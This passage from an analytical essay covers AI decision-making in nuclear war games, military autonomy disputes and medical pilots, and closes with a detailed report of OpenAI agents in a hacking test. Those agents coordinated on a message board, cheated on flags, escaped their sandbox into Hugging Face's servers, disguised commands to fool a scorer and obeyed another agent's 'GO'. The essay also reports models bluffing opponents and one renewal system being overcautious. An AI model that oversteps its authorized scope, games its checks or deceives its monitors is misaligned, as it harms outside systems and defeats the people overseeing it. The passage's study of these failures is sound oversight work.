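GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, though the sample was small (one of six seats compared with eight of eight). Against other models, it won none of its four open-ended games but six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that this restraint failed when defeat was otherwise certain. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

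The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games were about tests of an alliance and shifts in power between states. In one game with a deadline, the model was told that the enemy was about to attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it was told that the leader's government faced destruction and that it should consider all options. A model that used nuclear weapons in these games was therefore partly following its prompt.

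The scenario about mineral rights is better evidence, because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns won everything. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in both of its games and won both. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early runs of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which would suggest that the deadline itself matters. But he reports no figures for those runs, and the scenario isn't on his list of open-ended games.

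Either explanation is a problem for safety testing. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request could make an agent less accurate, and in Payne's games a change of circumstances altered what the model was willing to do. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it the most cautious of the three models.

### Recognizing a danger without acting on it

Some of the worst forecasts came from models that had already described the danger. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning with two turns left. It wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but that "desperation may override those constraints". It then predicted a nuclear test or similar demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities (850) and won the game.

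Another of Payne's examples is weaker. On the last turn of a first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real attack, but forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as a disastrous mistake because full nuclear war followed. But this was the game in which an accident turned GPT-5.2's final warning into an attack. Gemini underestimated how extreme the threat would be, but correctly forecast one.

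Models also wrote that they might be overconfident, but this had no visible effect on their decisions. Playing against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and that its analytical approach might make it overconfident. In the same turn, it threatened the other side's cities. Theron found something similar with small models solving math problems, except that those models rarely expressed doubt.

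Payne chose these quotations from about 780,000 words and doesn't say how often such cases occurred. The instructions also required models to assess their own abilities every turn, so a sentence about overconfidence may just be a typical answer to that request. Comparing a model's choices on turns where it expressed doubt with its choices on other turns would give better evidence.

Claude's forecasts were at least 200 points too low 6% of the time, Gemini's 8% and GPT-5.2's 11%. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it falls within 50 points of the actual choice. By that standard, 66% of Claude's forecasts were accurate, compared with 51% of Gemini's and 59% of GPT-5.2's. The standard is loose for conventional conflict, because only 50 points separate limited sanctions (20) from a ground offensive with sustained bombardment (70).

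The same scale makes it hard to judge how honest the models were. Payne reports that Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time at low stakes, but that at higher stakes it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. He describes this as a cunning way to build trust and then exploit it. If he used the 50-point standard here too, an action five steps from the signal could still count as a match at the low end of the scale, while from about 250 up a one-step difference would usually count as a mismatch. The scoring may therefore account for some of the contrast, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of Claude's mismatches at high stakes were more aggressive than its signals.

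Nobody should rely on a model's announced intentions in a setting like this, although the game invited models to bluff. Their handling of accidents is more worrying. After an accident, the model received a notice that the escalation was unintended and a prompt to consider telling its opponent. No model explicitly told its opponent, and models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression.

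### Role-play, incentives and missing human players

The models were playing characters, and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini wrote about projecting "unpredictable bravado", it was repeating its briefing almost word for word, which is poor evidence that it has a strategic personality of its own. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This supports his comparison between models, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without a character to play.

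The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing territory. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening cities earned no more than a lesser nuclear threat, which gave a side that wanted its threats to count a reason to strike first. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war in the same turn, so a one-sided attack on the enemy's cities could count as a win.

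Under these rules, it is unsurprising that no model surrendered. The models mostly followed the incentives, but they had some freedom to resist them. In one first-strike game, Claude treated the report of an imminent attack as doubtful, so it began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and it went on to win. GPT-5.2 kept avoiding escalation in open-ended games even as it lost them.

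Payne's scoring did not count deaths. A trustworthy decision-maker would have given them weight anyway, though a model that believes it is playing a game has less reason to. Such omissions matter outside war games too, because people who deploy an agent usually give it a goal and a way to measure success, and both are likely to leave out some of what they care about.

No people played the same game for comparison, which is the hardest objection to answer. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders did not earn points for escalating. People who knew they were playing a game might also have used nuclear weapons freely.

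According to Payne, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues found that several LLMs tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. Because it included people, this study is better evidence of a gap between models and people than Payne's tournament, but the models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old.

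Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models, not about human conflict. This is a serious limitation for them because they study war games, whose purpose is to learn how people decide. But someone deciding how far to trust a language model needs data about language models.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models may have escalated because their training text lacked examples of restraint. Classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while the private discussions where officials express doubts rarely become training text. This gap would resemble the lack of detours in the taxi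 networks' training. Panda and Reddie admit that this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, different training text might help more than a different architecture, and they suggest that strategists write more about de-escalation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon on reliability and authority

The dispute over autonomous weapons concerns a narrower task, selecting and attacking targets. It arose during negotiations over a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on using Claude for surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons.

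Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's case on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and wrote that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons couldn't be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards didn't exist yet.

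Amodei didn't object to these weapons in principle. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defense, and that the Department hadn't accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. In his statement, he gave no error rates or test results and didn't specify how reliable a system would have to be. Anthropic knows its product well, but outsiders can't check its judgment. Making the claim was also a financial risk, since Anthropic's executives said the dispute could cost the company billions of dollars.

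Amodei agreed that the Department makes military decisions and that it may choose contractors who share its views. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published a week later, he added that the restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. If a drone loses contact with its operator during a battle, for example, a ban on autonomous attacks determines whether it may fire, which is an operational decision.

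The Pentagon's side is available mainly through news reports and Amodei's account of its demands. Amodei says the Department would sign contracts only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Pentagon as holding that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action. In court, the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude, and could risk disabling military systems during operations.

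These reported arguments are about who should decide and whether a tool will work when a commander needs it. None includes the claim that a language model is reliable enough to choose targets, which is a different kind of reliability. Both sides could therefore be right on their main point, since the models may be too unreliable for such weapons and the military may still be the proper body to judge that. The Pentagon's "governable" principle requires that people be able to deactivate a system, but it doesn't settle whether a manufacturer should have any of that control.

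### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

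What counts as appropriate human judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, without approving each target. A contract for "any lawful use" could therefore include fully autonomous weapons. The directive is also the Department's own policy, so the Department can change it alone, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to change a restriction in a contract.

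Judgment exercised in advance is only as good as the commander's ability to predict what the weapon will do. This supports the kind of reliability testing that Rabanser and colleagues propose, under conditions that include time pressure and the prospect of losing. Payne's results are a reason to include those conditions, but they don't measure how well any model would distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

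### The court rulings

In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. One of the laws involved is meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. Anthropic sued on March 9, alleging retaliation for its views on AI safety. The Justice Department replied that the government acted because the company refused to accept contract terms.

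Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked that designation on March 26. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". In August, she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless".

The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld, by two votes to one, a second designation made under a different rule. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". As reported, neither ruling decided whether language models are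 reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The rest of the federal government could still use the company's products, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

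## Medical decisions, with and without a doctor

Medicine offers better evidence than war on how language models affect serious decisions, because clinics make the same kinds of decisions every day and can follow up with patients. Models already check clinicians' work and advise patients directly. Utah has approved a system meant to renew prescriptions without waiting for a doctor, but doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the program began.

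### A second check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Its first software for clinicians followed fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of cases they saw. An early LLM assistant helped somewhat, but Penda wanted a tool that would interrupt only at important points, because clinicians start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

Penda and OpenAI developed AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit, while the clinician made every decision. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for advice and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician had to look at.

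*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without access to this tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, and that most errors still occurred when clinicians had the tool.

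The physicians judged records rather than patients, so part of the gain may have come from better notes. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so only a very large study could detect a benefit of this size. Penda planned a randomized trial with PATH, a health nonprofit, to measure patient outcomes.

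OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, and the gains also depended on Penda actively encouraging its clinicians to use the tool. The study is still good evidence that AI can assist clinicians. A checker that misses most errors can be useful if the clinician would have made them anyway, but a system that missed as many could not be trusted to decide alone.

### Advice to the public

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice have no clinician to check the answer. Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, studied this situation with 1,298 people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or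 any source they would normally use.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without an assigned model.

Part of the loss came from people often leaving out symptoms, which the models didn't always ask about. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, usually along with other suggestions, and many participants didn't pick the right one. Bean and colleagues also tested the models with simulated patients, but those results didn't predict how real people would do. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on exam questions or with other chatbots acting as patients could therefore miss the problem.

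On their own, the models did well only at naming conditions, a limit the common summary leaves out. They chose the right course of action in just 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. All three models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a current model whose questions are better would perform.

A newer test did not involve human users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the Icahn School of Medicine's evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 scenarios written by clinicians and compared its advice with physicians' decisions about how urgently to seek care.

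Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reported that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies it assessed. The service correctly handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. According to Digital Health Insights, it described the danger in a case of early respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait. Claude similarly described an opponent's desperation in Payne's games but forecast only a demonstration. NDTV reported that ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts also appeared inconsistently when patients described suicidal thoughts.

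Patients leaving things out doesn't explain these failures. However, the 52% rate depends on how many difficult cases the researchers included, so it isn't the rate real users would face. A hospital would also need to know how often a service sends people to the emergency department unnecessarily, since one that sent everybody there would never miss an emergency.

### How Utah's renewal system works

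Doctronic, a telehealth company, limits its system to a much narrower decision, whether a patient can continue a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. The system is allowed to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a medicine or change a dose.

Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. Federal law still applies, but the U.S. Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

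The list has about 190 drugs, including medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The state says the list also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it includes metformin, for which the state acknowledges that kidney tests are relevant, and four other drugs for which the state later proposed requiring laboratory results.

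A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software checks that the names match and reads the drug and dose.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
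3. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If they conflict, suggest a complication or make the case too complex, it sends the case to a doctor.

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the company uses First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, to check for interactions, allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug.

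Under the agreement, doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. News reports differ on these numbers. For example, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much stricter test.

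### Who is liable

The agreement doesn't affect patients' right to sue. Utah's licensing division gave up only its power to act against Doctronic for these renewals, or against clinicians just because their names appear on them.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the cap for renewals. It reasoned that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

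Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for any harm. But Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company would be responsible in the same way, because courts have hardly had to consider the question (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

### Early results and the medical board's objection

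In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment, since a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the program was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't answer the board's concern about what would happen once that review ended.

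Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Overall, 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one doctor. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

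At the same rates, the system would approve 720 of 1,000 renewal requests. The first doctor would have wanted more information about 65 of those 720, and neither doctor would have approved about 22. Many of these renewals may have been harmless. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement with a risk above "minor-to-moderate". It also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

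The 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with it, which could only raise the rate. The state's slides include a fairer comparison, in which doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, working from information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the reviewer might not have known that anything was missing. The state has started an independent evaluation.

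Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Critics objected that this finding wasn't peer-reviewed, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The finding also covered urgent care rather than prescription renewals, and agreement on actual renewals turned out to be lower.

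### Missing records

Much of the dispute is about patient information that no model could infer. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but it may not show a recent blood test, new kidney disease or a pregnancy, all of which may be in the patient's full health record. In its own memorandum, the state acknowledges that such gaps matter most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

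Officials still decided not to require the full record. They pointed out that doctors often approve refills with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. An estimated 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and people also die because they stop taking their medicines. The officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, but let them decline both.

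This is a reasonable argument if the alternative is no medicine. It is weaker for patients who would otherwise have seen a doctor, and the pilot attracts both kinds. Comparing their health with other patients' health won't settle the matter, because patients choose the service themselves. The kidney-stone records have the same problem.

The officials were stricter about particular drugs. They proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. For two blood thinners and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, they proposed asking about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery, and referring any "yes" to a doctor. According to the slides, one drug has come off the list.

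### How much of the safety comes from the model

The pilot comes close to governable autonomy because it leaves so little to the model. The state decides which drugs are eligible and forbids dose changes. Surescripts and First Data Bank supply facts that the model might otherwise get wrong, and a pharmacist can stop a renewal before the patient gets it. The state can end the pilot at any time.

The model contributes mainly by interviewing the patient, interpreting the answers and recognizing when a case needs a doctor. Recognizing such cases requires the discrimination that Barkan and colleagues found lacking in many agents. Doctronic's results look better, perhaps because the questions are fixed in advance and the system can be cautious. Someone could measure how much the model adds by comparing it with an ordinary questionnaire that uses the same drug list, databases and rules. If the questionnaire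 did as well, the pilot would be good evidence for careful system design but would show very little about the judgment of language models.

The safeguards also mostly depend on patients being honest. An outside security test found vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, though the state considers the risk to typical users low and reports firm blocks on controlled substances.

The audits are the weakest part. Doctronic's proposal lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. The audits also cover too few patients to detect rare harms reliably. If the system approved a dangerous renewal for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients was affected, and a 29% chance that none of the first 1,250 was. Once doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals, they can find recurring problems but will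 miss most individual mistakes.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now declines. That would reduce unnecessary referrals, but the earlier results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Utah negotiates its safeguards case by case. The European Union's AI Act sets a general rule in Article 14, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the degree of autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

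- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it wouldn't automatically rule out Utah's third phase. The requirement that a person be able to reverse an output would be harder to meet. A doctor who reviews a sample at the end of the month can cancel the remaining supply but can't undo the effects of pills the patient has already taken. Regulators would probably have to ask whether the pharmacist's check and the referral rules were enough.

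These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, which include emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. As adopted in 2024, the Act put many medical devices in the second group.

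### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has already moved beyond prescription renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots the state announced in October. One lets an app from Nolla Health score a patient's acne from photographs and write a first prescription. The app can choose from only eight topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects that AI shouldn't practice medicine by itself and doubts it can meet the standards that apply to doctors.

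The state seems to have learned from the first pilot. Nolla met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Under the agreement, the AI's prescriptions must match doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time before doctors reduce their involvement, a standard that Doctronic's 91% would not have met. By then, the AI must also never have missed a case that it should have stopped or sent to a doctor.

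The second standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the system can miss a case only when a patient shouldn't get the drug. If five of the 100 patients in the first phase were unsuitable, a system that missed one unsuitable patient in ten would still have a 59% chance of catching all five.

Success with one drug may also be weak evidence of success with another. Doctronic could score well overall despite making poor decisions about blood thinners if most of its patients take cholesterol pills or birth control. Separate results for each class of drug would show this, but rarely requested drugs would take much longer to test.

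Renewals are also safer to automate than most medical decisions. A clinician has already chosen the treatment, so the system doesn't have to predict what a new one will do, and the patient has usually taken it without serious harm. The 90-day limit gives someone another chance to notice a problem, although a patient on a blood thinner could bleed badly before then. Most importantly, the system can send doubtful cases to a doctor, with little downside beyond a delay.

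Emergency triage has no equally safe default. Telling a patient to wait can be fatal, and sending every patient to hospital would slow treatment for those who need it most. Good results on renewals therefore justify more autonomy for renewals, and perhaps a supervised trial of a similar decision, but they are weak evidence that a model could run an emergency department.

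## OpenAI's agents in 2026: acting outside their authority

Utah's prescription system can send any case it can't handle to a doctor. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on hacking tasks that many of them couldn't solve, and gave them no similar option. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

### The assignment

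The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the instructions clearly limited agents to that weakness and warned that other methods would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another research organization. OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

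OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet. It also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

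About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### From cheating to a break-in

On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target.

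But the agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected. Some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others.

Many agents tried to get details of the scorer from Hugging Face's private data. They got past the barriers around their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

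About 700 agents took part in the attack, at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but most agents never found the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part. Misconduct can therefore be rare across all runs but very common in one unusual situation.

Transcripts show that some of the agents knew they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These statements contradict early coverage, such as Fortune's (2026) report in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't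 trying to break things". That could still be true, because an agent can know that it lacks permission without intending any damage.

A few agents held back. One identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. But no agent tried to alert a person, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that they had no way to report what they had seen, though they hadn't looked for one.

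### Who noticed, and what they stopped

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. The dates below come mainly from its technical report:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident still didn't know how important this was |
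| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | It took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion | It locked out the remaining agents |
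| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model |

Hugging Face stopped the intruders a week before OpenAI realized that they were its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI publicly admitted its role on July 21.

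The response to the June 27 alert is the clearest failure of oversight. The monitoring worked, and staff traced the activity to the right test, but they let the test continue. Governable autonomy requires people to stop and correct errors as well as detect them. The attack lost most of its momentum early on July 12, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

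OpenAI reports that the monitoring it now uses, which scans agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

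A monitor also needs records that agents can't change. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false output that agents produced while developing a way to disguise their commands. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and were mostly aimed at the scorer rather than people, but a method that fools a scorer could also mislead a human reviewer.

The outside investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the scope they agreed with the company excluded how well its safeguards worked. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and open the worst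 ones to independent investigation. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### The Medicare portal and GPT-6.1 Astra

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal for Medicare, the U.S. health insurance program for older and disabled people. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government in September.

The access therefore went unnoticed for at least a month, and possibly for nearly three. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI contacted the victim on the day it found the connection, but in the Medicare case, at least part of the delay came after the discovery. Prompt notice matters even when the developer has already stopped its agent, because only the owner of a system can change its passwords, check its records and warn the people whose data it holds.

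OpenAI has paused training twice since the breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) cited the breach and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

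The second pause, in late September, was broader and covered the training, testing and use of OpenAI's most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent in training that got past network controls and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed U.S. government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company.

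OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on September 28. That description could fit a model that fails once in ten runs or once in 10,000. Finding the problem before release is a success for testing, but withholding a model from customers doesn't protect anyone from agents inside the company. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was never meant for release.

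### Why this differs from a lack of knowledge

Better knowledge would help with many of the failures in earlier cases. The taxi networks, for example, had no accurate map, and Barkan and colleagues' agents couldn't tell which tasks they would fail. Better knowledge doesn't help in the same way when an agent recognizes a limit and crosses it, because a more accurate world model also makes the agent more likely to succeed at what it shouldn't be doing. Good calibration doesn't prevent this either, because an agent can be 99% sure that an action will work and just as sure that nobody has authorized it.

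The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their methods. If they had known it wouldn't, they would probably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would still have been willing to break the rules, and would have submitted flags obtained by cheating. METR has seen milder cheating on its time-horizon tasks.

Some cases fall between the two kinds of failure. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization, although the other agent had no authority to give it. OpenAI concluded that its agents don't consistently distrust goals from other agents. An organization that runs many agents should therefore make sure that permission comes through a channel the agents can't write to.

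### Does more capability make it worse?

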